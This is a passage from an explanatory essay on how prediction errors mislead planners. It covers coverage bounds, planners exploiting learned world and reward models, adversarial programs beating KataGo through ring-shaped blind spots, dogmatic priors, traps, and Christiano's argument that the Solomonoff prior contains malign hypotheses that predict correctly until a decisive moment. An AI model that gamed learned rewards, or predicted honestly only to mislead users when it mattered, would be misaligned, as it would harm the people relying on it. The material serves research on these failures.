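It also loses nothing if η is below Δ² / (1.4 · κ), because the bound then guarantees a loss smaller than Δ, and any wrong choice would lose at least Δ. Similarly, Smith and Winkler found that the highest estimate belongs to the best option more often when the true values are further apart.

For example, with κ = 100 and Δ = 0.1, a gap below about 0.00007 bits guarantees the right choice. If Δ is 0.01, the gap must be a hundred times smaller for the same guarantee. A wide separation can't make up for bad coverage. With the 20 switches, Δ is 0.25, but κ is over a million, so the guarantee requires a gap below 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ bits, and the actual gap is about 18 times that.

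The result also does not apply if the planner may randomize, because it can then mix the best policy with a tiny share of a worse one, leaving no smallest difference in value. Δ is also a property of the ideal mixture. Someone who has only the approximate predictor cannot reliably calculate Δ from the predictor's values, because the errors in those values may be as large as Δ.

### Rare environments and rare actions

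In Li and Teng's construction, large errors occur in an environment that was rare in training, while with the switches they occur after actions that were rare in training. Suwandi's joint-rarity theorem gives the conditions under which the two kinds of rarity multiply.

Suppose one mine in a thousand contains gas. In the training data, the behaviour policy opened a certain vent in one run in a thousand, independently of the gas. A planner now works in a mine with gas and opens the vent every time.

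If a detector reveals the gas before the planner acts, the planner needs forecasts of what happens after someone opens the vent in a gassy mine. Only one training run in a million contained that combination, so errors in those forecasts can count a million times as much as they did in training. If nothing reveals the gas before the last forecast, the planner's history looks the same as it would in any other mine. One training run in a thousand contained such a history, so the multiplier is only 1,000. But if the planner opens the vent before knowing about the gas, and opening it reveals the gas, the multiplier is again a million for all later forecasts, because they concern an open vent in a mine known to contain gas.

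In general, the multiplier at a given point is the coverage fraction there times

(current weight of the true environment) / (prior weight of the true environment).

This second factor measures how strongly the history so far points to the true environment. It ranges from 1, if the history gives no evidence about the environment, to 1/w, if the history leaves no doubt. The rarity of the planner's environment therefore raises this factor only once the planner has evidence of which environment it is in.

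For the total expected squared error in a true environment of weight w, this gives a ceiling of

1.4 · (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

Apart from the factor κ, this bound has the same form as Li and Teng's. Under the Solomonoff prior, 1/w is roughly 2^K, so the extra error can be of order κη2^K. With κ = 1,000, a gap of a millionth of a bit allows about as much extra error as a gap of a thousandth of a bit did in Li and Teng's setting.

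Suwandi also proves that the product is unavoidable for some environments. He adapts the rare-prefix construction by adding a choice of action. After the irregular opening block, the behaviour policy chooses at random once, and with a small probability it takes an unusual action for the rest of the run. The new policy always takes that action. If the probability is one in a thousand, each bad forecast placed after the unusual action adds a thousandth as much to the training gap as before, so the same gap allows about a thousand times as many bad forecasts. The construction works for infinitely many computable environments in a single universal mixture.

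Suwandi shows that the bad predictor in this proof can be computable, since a finite table of forecasts is enough, but he does not limit the table's size or the time needed to produce it. He leaves open whether limiting computing resources would improve the worst case. Like Li and Teng's result, the theorem describes a worst case, not what ordinary training produces.

The multiplier suggests what sort of data would help. Training on more mines with gas raises w, but it does not lower κ if hardly anyone opens the vent in the new runs either. Training on runs that follow the new policy does lower κ. If a share γ of the training runs follow it from beginning to end, its κ is at most 1/γ, so one run in a hundred caps κ at 100. But the policy the planner chooses depends on the predictor, so after retraining on the added runs, the planner may choose a policy that those runs do not cover.

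### Close to the ideal planner, but perhaps not to the truth

The joint-rarity theorem is about forecasts in one true environment. The planning bounds, including the one for well-separated policies, compare the planner with one that uses the exact Bayesian mixture, rather than one that knows the true environment. They measure both planners by the mixture's values.

Suwandi illustrates the difference with two equally probable environments. In one, the left-hand lever gives a reward of 1 and the right-hand lever gives 0; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Under the mixture, each lever has an expected reward of one half. Suppose the ideal planner breaks ties by pulling the left-hand lever, while an approximate predictor rates the right-hand lever very slightly above one half. As that error shrinks, the training gap shrinks towards zero, and κ is only 2 if the behaviour policy pulls each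 lever half the time. But the approximate planner still always pulls the right-hand lever. Its expected loss under the mixture is zero, because its loss in one environment cancels its gain in the other. If the true environment is the one where the left-hand lever gives the reward, however, the approximate planner gets 0 and the ideal planner gets 1.

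## What have experiments with planners and learned models found?

The worst-case theorems bound the errors that a small training gap permits, but they don't establish which errors trained models make or whether planners encounter them. Experimenters have added errors to models by hand to see how the errors affect a planner, let planners search learned models and then carried out the plans, and trained opponents to find a program's mistakes.

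### The same total error in different places

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which they could choose exactly where a model makes errors. The grid is eight squares by eight, divided by a wall with one door. An agent has to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 moves, and the best policy needs 11 to 13. Twelve numbers describe the world at each moment. Six matter for the task: the agent's coordinates, the key's coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six have no effect on the task. They record a colour that stays fixed for the whole run, a switch that flips at every step, and the positions of two objects that move at random.

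The experimenters made 48 models by adding random noise to each step predicted by the true rules of this world, with one noise level for the numbers that matter and another for the scenery. They used the same planner with every model. It tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model, rated the predicted end positions with a table of exact optimal values, made the first move of the best sequence, and planned again from the agent's actual position. They did 300 runs with each model.

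Total error here is the squared error of each model when run ten steps ahead under random actions, averaged over the steps and all twelve numbers. With a model that had noise only in the scenery and a total error of 0.151, the agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of runs, the same as with a model that had no added noise. With another model that had a total error of 0.152 but most of its noise in the numbers that matter, the agent reached the goal in 37 per cent of runs. A model with higher total error could even give better results. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with a model that had very noisy scenery and a total error of 1.86, but in only 69 per cent with a model that had a total error of 0.081, about three quarters of it in the numbers that matter.

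The paper's alternative measure, decision-relevant prediction error, takes the same average over only the six numbers that matter and weights each by how much the optimal value changes when that number changes. Across the 48 noisy models and seven trained neural networks, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that more error always goes with less success. For decision-relevant error, the correlation was −0.84 across all 55 models and −0.98 across the 48 noisy ones.

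Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because the planner never reads the scenery and so, as the paper proves, noise there cannot hurt it. The correlation of −0.25 also depends on how widely the experimenters varied the scenery noise. With a narrower range, total error would have predicted success better. But the 60-point difference between two models with almost the same total error still shows how much the location of an error can matter, even when no planner or opponent has sought out a harmful one.

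Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second task in the same world, the fixed colour determines which of two squares is the goal, and stepping on the other one ends the run with a penalty. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour to a model with equally strong noise on the flipping switch. In the original task, the agent succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with either model. In the new task, success stayed at 97 per cent with the noisy switch but fell to 82 per cent with the noisy colour, and the agent walked into the penalty square in 35 of 240 runs. The noisy-colour model had the lower total error. Because it was the same model in both tasks, no test of the model alone could have revealed the problem.

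The errors in the noisy models were added artificially, but another error arose through training. A neural network learned the world from 12,000 random moves. An agent that moves at random seldom finds the key, so the training data included very few pickups. The network's average error was small on each of the twelve numbers. At the moment of pickup, however, it predicted a value of 0.19 for the carrying indicator, and the planner treats the door as openable only if this value is at least 0.5. The planner therefore rejected every plan that led through the door. The agent stayed on the near side of the wall and never reached the goal, although the network's total error was no worse than that of noisy models with 97 per cent success.

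This is the same kind of error as the one after the factory alarm, but it arose from ordinary training. It couldn't be detected from the average error on the carrying indicator, since a network trained on better data had a slightly higher average error (0.080 against 0.070) and still reached the goal in about three quarters of its runs. The agent's experience didn't reveal the error either, because the network underrated the only plan that would have worked, so the agent never tried it.

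Decision-relevant error is also an average, so it can miss such events. Among the seven trained networks, the one with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded in only 4 per cent of runs. Its training had left out the scenery, and its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data. Using the measure also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate this from data, they assigned about 40 per cent of the weight to the scenery, and the measure became no better than total error. Wrongly adding the fixed colour to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. The experimenters can write down the right list for a world of twelve numbers, but nobody has such a list for a model that predicts camera images.

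### Plans that exploit the model

Reinforcement learning researchers call it model exploitation when a planner finds behaviour that does well in the model but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the model but lower in the true environment. The paper proves that if the planner may choose from all policies, including those that change over time, a model is not exploitable only if it ranks policies exactly as the environment does, apart from degenerate cases in which every policy has the same value. But the proof establishes only that a reversed pair exists. A planner may never reach it, and the loss may be tiny.

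Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what planners actually reach. They used published world models, which are neural networks that predict, in compressed form, what a camera will see after a series of actions. In one task, called Wall, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The planner scores each plan by its predicted cost, which is lower when the predicted outcome is closer to a picture of the goal. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, then samples similar sequences for the next round. For each of 148 problems, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, always from the same starting point.

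The share of plans that reached the goal rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30. With a search of 60 rounds, it was 28 per cent. Meanwhile the predicted cost kept falling. The planner solved 122 problems at some point, but by round 30 its plans for 64 of them no longer worked. In all 61 cases where a comparison was possible, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked.

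The experimenters also compared the candidate plans within a single round. In round 10, on average, 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. In round 20, only 44 per cent did, and the rest was model error, so by then the planner was selecting plans mostly for the model's mistakes.

This failure came from a mistake in the published training data for Wall. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the search favoured actions that were too large because the model underestimated their effect. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan's success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent,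 and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

The model's predicted cost was little better than chance at telling plans that failed from plans that succeeded, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes sense, because the planner had already optimised every plan for low predicted cost.

Not every planner had the problem. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8 per cent or less, including two with no such failures. Observing the result of a plan and then planning again also helps. On Wall, an agent that searched for only ten rounds, carried out the plan and then planned once more reached the goal 88 per cent of the time.

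A search can also make a model's forecasts far too optimistic without making the plans much worse. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its planner adjusts the robot's actions step by step to lower the predicted distance from the goal. They reset the simulator to the same state before each test and measured the predicted and actual distances in the units of the model's internal representation. The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps of adjustment, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. During the search, the difference between the actual and predicted distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7. In the terms used for the optimizer's curse, the extra search added much disappointment but very little regret.

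The same study shows that a model's accuracy depends on where the options come from. At 300 points in the maze, Liu and colleagues used the model to predict which of eight action sequences recorded during data collection would end nearest the goal. It picked the best one 27 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the eight options were instead the winners of eight separate searches, it picked the best one 12 per cent of the time. Some of that drop may have occurred because the winners were probably more alike than the recordings, and so harder to tell apart. But similarity can't explain why the average overestimate also rose, from 1.9 for the recordings to 17.4 for the winners. Even so, the plan the model chose from the winners ended closer to the goal than the one it chose from the recordings (24.3 against 30.1), because the recorded actions had not been aimed at the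 goal.

A learned reward can mislead a planner in the same way as a learned model of the world. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained reward models on judgements about which of two robot behaviours is better, then had a planner search for behaviour with a high predicted reward. Harder search cut the true return by up to 76 per cent, even though the reward models still predicted 75 to 97 per cent of held-out judgements correctly. In one task with human judgements, the robot opened a drawer in 0 of 20 runs, although the imitation policy that the search started from had opened it in 10 out of 10.

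Several other experiments found little or no exploitation. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into place. This fits the results of Tian and colleagues, whose planners lost at most 8 per cent of solved problems on the same task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one control task, and attributes this to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the predicted return exceeded the achieved return by about 2 units for every planner at the shortest horizon, but a planner that follows gradients did not exploit the model more than one that samples at random. *IMWM* (2026) reports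 that replacing a learned model with the true dynamics barely improved the planner, so most of its failures came from a search too weak to find good plans.

These findings are compatible because a longer search helps while there are still better plans to find, and hurts once most of the plans that still score well are ones the model overrates. When that happens depends on the model, the task and the amount of search. The faulty Wall model had a normal validation loss, so the only reliable test in these experiments was to carry out the plans.

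### An opponent that looks for errors

An opponent can search for prediction errors deliberately, whereas a planner finds them by accident when they look like good plans. The clearest experiments come from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate who will win from a given position. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, and estimate that a recent version plays better than any human from about 64 visits.

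Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97 per cent of games. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this held even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, where a group of stones forms a ring and KataGo fails to detect the danger to it until too late. Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness, and human experts have learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

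In a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the program has this weakness because its network had learned a simple rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The training games contained so few exceptions that there was little pressure to learn a better rule. The developer thought the type of network also contributed, because it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and was more than 70 per cent confident of this general explanation. If this explanation is right, KataGo's blind spot resembles the missed key pickup, because both involve a rare event that decides the outcome.

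Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already added the first by starting at most a few tenths of a per cent of the program's training games from positions that contain rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

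The extra training worked well against old attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. The nine-round defender, with moderate search, lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program, with the same kind of access as before. The results below come from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27 per cent figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

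| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
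| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defended program in the table still lost many games to an attacker trained against it, even with enough search to play at about the level of top human players or above. The attackers differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Training the attackers took less computation than training the defences. The attacker that won 42 per cent of games against the nine-round defender used 26 per cent of that defender's training computation. Another used less than 5 per cent and won 81 per cent of games when the defender had 512 visits per move. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence and the extra search together largely stopped that attacker.

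The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of the developer's explanation that blamed the type of network. The scarcity of ring positions could still be a cause, but KataGo saw many such positions in its later training and still lost to new variants. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not involve rings. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

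In the peer-reviewed version, Tseng and colleagues (2025) still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker who can adapt, and no later published defence appears to have overturned this. They see some hope of making a program safe by training it on a wide enough range of attacks, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

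The Go attackers were separate programs that pursued their own goal and chose where KataGo's errors would matter, but the weakness they exploited came from KataGo's ordinary training. Likewise, the planners in the Wall task found an error that came from badly labelled data. These experiments show that trained predictors with good average scores can contain errors that a search will find and turn into failures. They are not evidence that a predictor contains hypotheses about agents whose aims determine where the predictor errs. The experimenters did not look for such hypotheses, and their results can be explained without them.

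## Can a predictor be right about everything it sees and still recommend bad actions?

The grid-world agent never tried the door, so it got no evidence that its network was wrong. A better learner, such as an exact Bayesian mixture that includes the true environment, can make the same kind of error and never correct it, even if its forecasts of everything that actually happens are accurate.

### Merging of opinions

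In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two observers who start with different priors and watch the same data will come to make almost identical forecasts of the entire future. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that the theorem requires one observer's distribution, Q, to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If Q generates the data, then with probability one the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event shrinks to zero.

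The condition is easy to violate. Suppose an observer is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, but it actually lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The observer gives every finite string of tosses a positive probability, but gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being 60 per cent, which in reality has probability one. The observer's forecast stays at 50 per cent however many tosses the observer sees.

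A mixture that contains the true environment meets the condition, because it gives every history at least w times its true probability. The theorem therefore applies to the mixture's predictions about the whole future, while the earlier bound on squared error covered only the next symbol. After enough days, the mixture will be nearly right about the chance of rain tomorrow, of 100 rainy days next year, and of no rain ever again.

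Once we fix a planner's policy, the policy and an environment together determine a distribution over histories, and the mixture's forecasts of what the policy will bring about merge with the truth. But suppose the policy never pulls a certain lever. Histories in which the agent pulls it have probability zero under both the true distribution and the mixture's, so they can't contribute to the difference between the two. The mixture can therefore be completely wrong about what the lever does while its forecasts still merge with the truth.

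### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage such a mistake can do. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives every computable environment a positive weight but makes the agent follow a policy that someone else has chosen. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do values, which are discounted averages of future rewards.

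1. Take a universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever.
3. Form a new mixture ξ′ from ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. The share of ν is then 1/(1 + ε) and the share of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). Every environment that had a positive weight in ξ still has one in ξ′.
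4. Let the agent follow π. Since ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, Bayesian updating never changes their shares.
5. Compare the agent's options after some history h. Leaving π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so under ξ′ it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Staying with π is worth exactly what it was worth under the original mixture, V_ξ^π(h).

As long as V_ξ^π(h) > ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one. The agent considers deviating from π only if it expects almost no value from following it.

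Suppose an agent has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, the right lever would give 1, and π is the policy of always pulling the left one. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the original mixture values π at more than 0.01 from the start. The punishing environment ν then has a share of about 99 per cent, so the agent would value the right lever at only 0.0099 even if the original mixture were certain that it gives 1 forever. The agent therefore always pulls the left lever and loses 0.7 at each step. It would switch if the value of the left lever fell to 0.005 while the original mixture valued the right lever at 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.0099 is about 0.0089, which is more than 0.005.

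When the agent follows π, the new mixture makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no one could distinguish the two using only data from left-hand pulls. The original mixture's forecasts become accurate as data accumulate, so the dogmatic agent's do too, including its estimate of its own policy's value.

The construction in step 2 requires ν, a copy of an entire mixture, to be one of the hypotheses, but Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture. In the adapted proof, each environment gets a partner that behaves identically along π and punishes every departure from it, and the prior gives the partner much more weight than the original. Leike and Hutter also say that this kind of reweighting can be applied to any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to actions, except for some environments in which the agent can always recover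 from mistakes.

The dogmatic prior is artificial, though. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, what an agent sees after one action is often evidence about other actions, because the same short program computes the consequences of all of them. Someone who has pulled one lever and studied the machinery usually has some idea of what the next lever does. The dogmatic prior is designed to remove this connection. The example proves that giving the truth positive weight isn't enough to make a planner act well, but it doesn't show that an ordinary prior would be this bad.

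### Dependence on the reference machine

Changing the universal machine behind the Solomonoff prior can produce the dogmatic prior. On the new machine, short programs run the old machine's programs with the punishment added, and running a program unchanged takes a prefix of about seven bits.

Changing the weights has little effect on a predictor. In the lever example, each environment keeps at least 1/101 of its former weight, so the ceiling on excess log loss rises by at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. For the 100-bit environment, it rises from 100 bits to about 107. But the planner can switch from pulling the better lever to never touching it. If the machine gives too much weight to a hypothesis that predicts badly, the predictor's observations reduce that weight. The planner multiplies the value of the right-hand lever by about 1/101, but nothing it observes while pulling the left-hand lever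 changes that factor.

Leike and Hutter give a second example, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions. Their machine reads m extra bits before each program and reverses the agent's action at every step where the corresponding bit is 1. Under the resulting prior, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The machine adds a constant m bits to a predictor's error bound, which is enough to leave the predictor without a useful guarantee for those m steps. The result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases and the machine stays the same.

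It would help to identify a natural machine and insist on using it. Leike and Hutter call both of their machines unnatural, and they consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. But the machine for the dogmatic prior has a fairly short description if π is simple, and we would still have to choose the reference machine. They also mention Markus Müller's attempt to define natural machines by how easily machines imitate one another, which failed because the distribution over machines he was looking for does not exist.

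These results weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. It does maximise expected reward averaged over computable environments, but the weights in that average come from the machine. Legg and Hutter had proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close to the minimum as one likes when someone else's universal mixture supplies the weights. For some choice of mixture, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. (An AIXI that cared only about the next reward would still predict well, because it would have no reason to fear a later punishment.)

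AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because whenever a rival departs from a given policy, some computable environment rewards the policy forever from that point and gives the rival nothing. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts this result and adds that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

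### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists had described the same problem two decades earlier, without needing a strange prior. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would do, including in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker equilibrium, in which each player's strategy need only be a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs need only be correct about the situations that play actually reaches. A player can therefore hold a false belief about unreached situations indefinitely.

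Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, analyze a game based on a model of tax policy by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, then a citizen decides whether to invest. Luck brings the citizen 2 or 0 with equal probability, so 1 on average. An investment costs 1 and returns 2. The citizen keeps the proceeds if redistribution is low, but receives 1 in any case if it is high, minus the cost of any investment. The government's payoff equals the citizen's, plus a half for fairness if redistribution is high.

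| Policy | Does the citizen invest? | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | No | 1 | 1.5 |
| Low redistribution, as the government imagines it | No | 1 | 1 |
| Low redistribution, in reality | Yes | 2 | 2 |

If the government believes the citizen would never invest, it chooses high redistribution. The citizen then sensibly doesn't invest, so the government sees what it expected. The government loses half a unit every time and has no evidence of the loss.

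A government that knew the citizen's payoffs could work out the mistake without trying the other policy, since an investment that costs 1 and returns 2 is worth making. Fudenberg and Levine stress that understanding causes can replace direct experience in this way. The dogmatic prior rules out this kind of knowledge.

Limited experience can even strengthen a false belief. In another of their examples, two countries each grant a monopoly to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the data, a country that refuses gets a welfare of zero, while a country that grants the monopoly gets a little over 3 on average. But if both countries refused together, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country would get 4. Experiments by one country at a time would produce more and more evidence for the wrong policy.

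Fudenberg and Levine think such ignorance causes substantial losses in practice. They examine laboratory experiments on ultimatum bargaining, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Players who refuse know what they are giving up, but proposers often lose money unknowingly because they can't tell which other offers would have been accepted. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the losses from refusing. Subjects usually play only about ten rounds, however, so the figures are weak evidence of how long the ignorance would last.

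*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that when the same players meet in a game repeatedly, Bayesian updating eventually leads them to predict accurately how the game will continue, provided each player's initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use. This condition is much like the one for merging. Players who know their own payoffs and maximise them end up playing as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The compatibility condition is demanding, and in some simple games with unknown payoffs, players almost never learn to predict one another.

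Even when the condition holds, the outcome may be poor. High redistribution without investment is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in which the citizen would refuse to invest if redistribution were low. Fudenberg and Levine ask why a citizen would do that when it would leave both sides worse off. The government never lowers redistribution, so nobody in the game finds out how the citizen would respond.

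### Exploration

An agent that sometimes tried other actions would discover mistakes of this kind. A Bayesian planner already does so when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up, but how often that happens depends on its prior and how heavily it discounts future rewards. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a player who chooses repeatedly between a safe option worth 0 and a new one that yields +1 or −1. In one case, the player expected the new option to succeed 40 per cent of the time, but it actually succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A player who discounted the future by half at each step never tried it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player used the better option about half of the time, with later choices given less weight according to the discount factor. But a player who expected a success rate of 25 per cent never tried an option that actually succeeded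 75 per cent of the time, even with a discount factor of 0.9.

More patience helps in ordinary games. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who meet random opponents and see only the actions taken in their own matches. In this model, sufficiently patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. But according to their 2009 paper, players can keep false beliefs about what would happen two or more departures from the usual path, however patient they are. Patience doesn't help the agent with the dogmatic prior either, because that agent expects to lose all future reward after a single departure.

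One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximised expected value. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. In the lever example, it would draw something other than the punishing environment about once in a hundred times. If pulling the right-hand lever was optimal in the environment it drew, the agent would pull it, receive a reward of 1, and reduce the weight of the punishing environment to zero. Other agents explore whenever they expect to learn enough from it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews these methods and explains that simpler ones can fail in general environments. For example, an agent that tries a random action with probability 1/t at step t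 may never learn about something that is visible only at increasingly rare moments.

The reviewed methods achieve asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. In the strong form, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best value achievable from its current situation. In the weak form, the gap between the two values goes to zero on average over time. Both guarantees hold for any choice of universal machine, so they avoid the objection to AIXI's optimality.

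### Traps

Judging an agent "from wherever the agent then is" creates a serious problem when there are traps, which are situations from which no later action can recover the lost value. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally, even if it has no prospect of reward, because no other policy would do any better from there. Leike and Hutter had already noted that an agent can satisfy the weak guarantee by walking into traps, and that one of the exploring agents has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

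Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume that no course of action in the true environment earns close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. An agent with the strong guarantee must then keep trying everything. For any event, with probability one, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated, because a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act.

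Suppose an agent repeatedly gets the chance to try something that has a one per cent risk of destroying it. Its probability of surviving a thousand trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The guarantee requires it to keep trying, so it will eventually be destroyed unless the opportunities stop.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from every mistake, so exploration only takes time and resources. The theorem also applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. An agent with a more modest aim can stop exploring sooner, but it needs some other reason to think that untried actions are no better than the ones it has tried.

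In the lever example, more observation of the usual kind can't tell the agent whether the right-hand lever is safe. Let p be the agent's probability that pulling this lever ends all reward for ever, and suppose that otherwise the lever gives a reward of 1 at every step. Its expected reward per step is then 1 − p, against 0.3 for the left-hand lever, so the agent should pull it only if p is below 0.7. Under the dogmatic prior, p is about 0.99, so the agent avoids the right-hand lever, which is disastrous if the lever is harmless and saves the agent if it isn't. The agent would see the same thing in both cases for as long as it pulled the left-hand lever. To choose well without risking the trap, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the machine works or, as Cohen and colleagues propose, a mentor who explores for it.

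## Could hypotheses inside the Solomonoff prior choose where it errs?

The Go attackers and the farmer with the soil samples were outside the predictor. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior could itself contain attackers. The prior gives some weight to every computable universe, and some of those universes may have inhabitants. If the inhabitants worked out that people elsewhere rely on the prior, they could try to influence its forecasts by controlling what their own universe contributes to those forecasts.

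A malign hypothesis is one that predicts well in general and errs where this serves the aims of agents it describes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expounds Christiano's argument and collects objections to it. The argument has six premises:

1. Some short programs describe universes that contain agents.
2. Some of those agents want to influence users of the prior, and can.
3. They can find streams of data on which important decisions depend, and reproduce them.
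4. The programs that contain such agents together weigh about as much as the honest hypothesis, or more. The honest hypothesis is the program that simulates the user's universe and reads off what the user's sensors record.
5. The agents predict correctly until a decisive moment.
6. Acting on the resulting forecast harms the user.

Nobody has proved the argument or found a way to test it. Most of the dispute is about how many bits each step costs.

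### Short programs with inhabitants

The Solomonoff prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning can therefore be shorter than one that describes a single room, because the room is full of detail that the universe's laws would generate. Xu gives the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. That program might be the shortest of these, even though it would take the longest to run.

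Xu shows how a roundabout program can be the shortest with an imagined version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks has to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put it in quotation marks and type out, tenfold, only the command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python. If the tenfold language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

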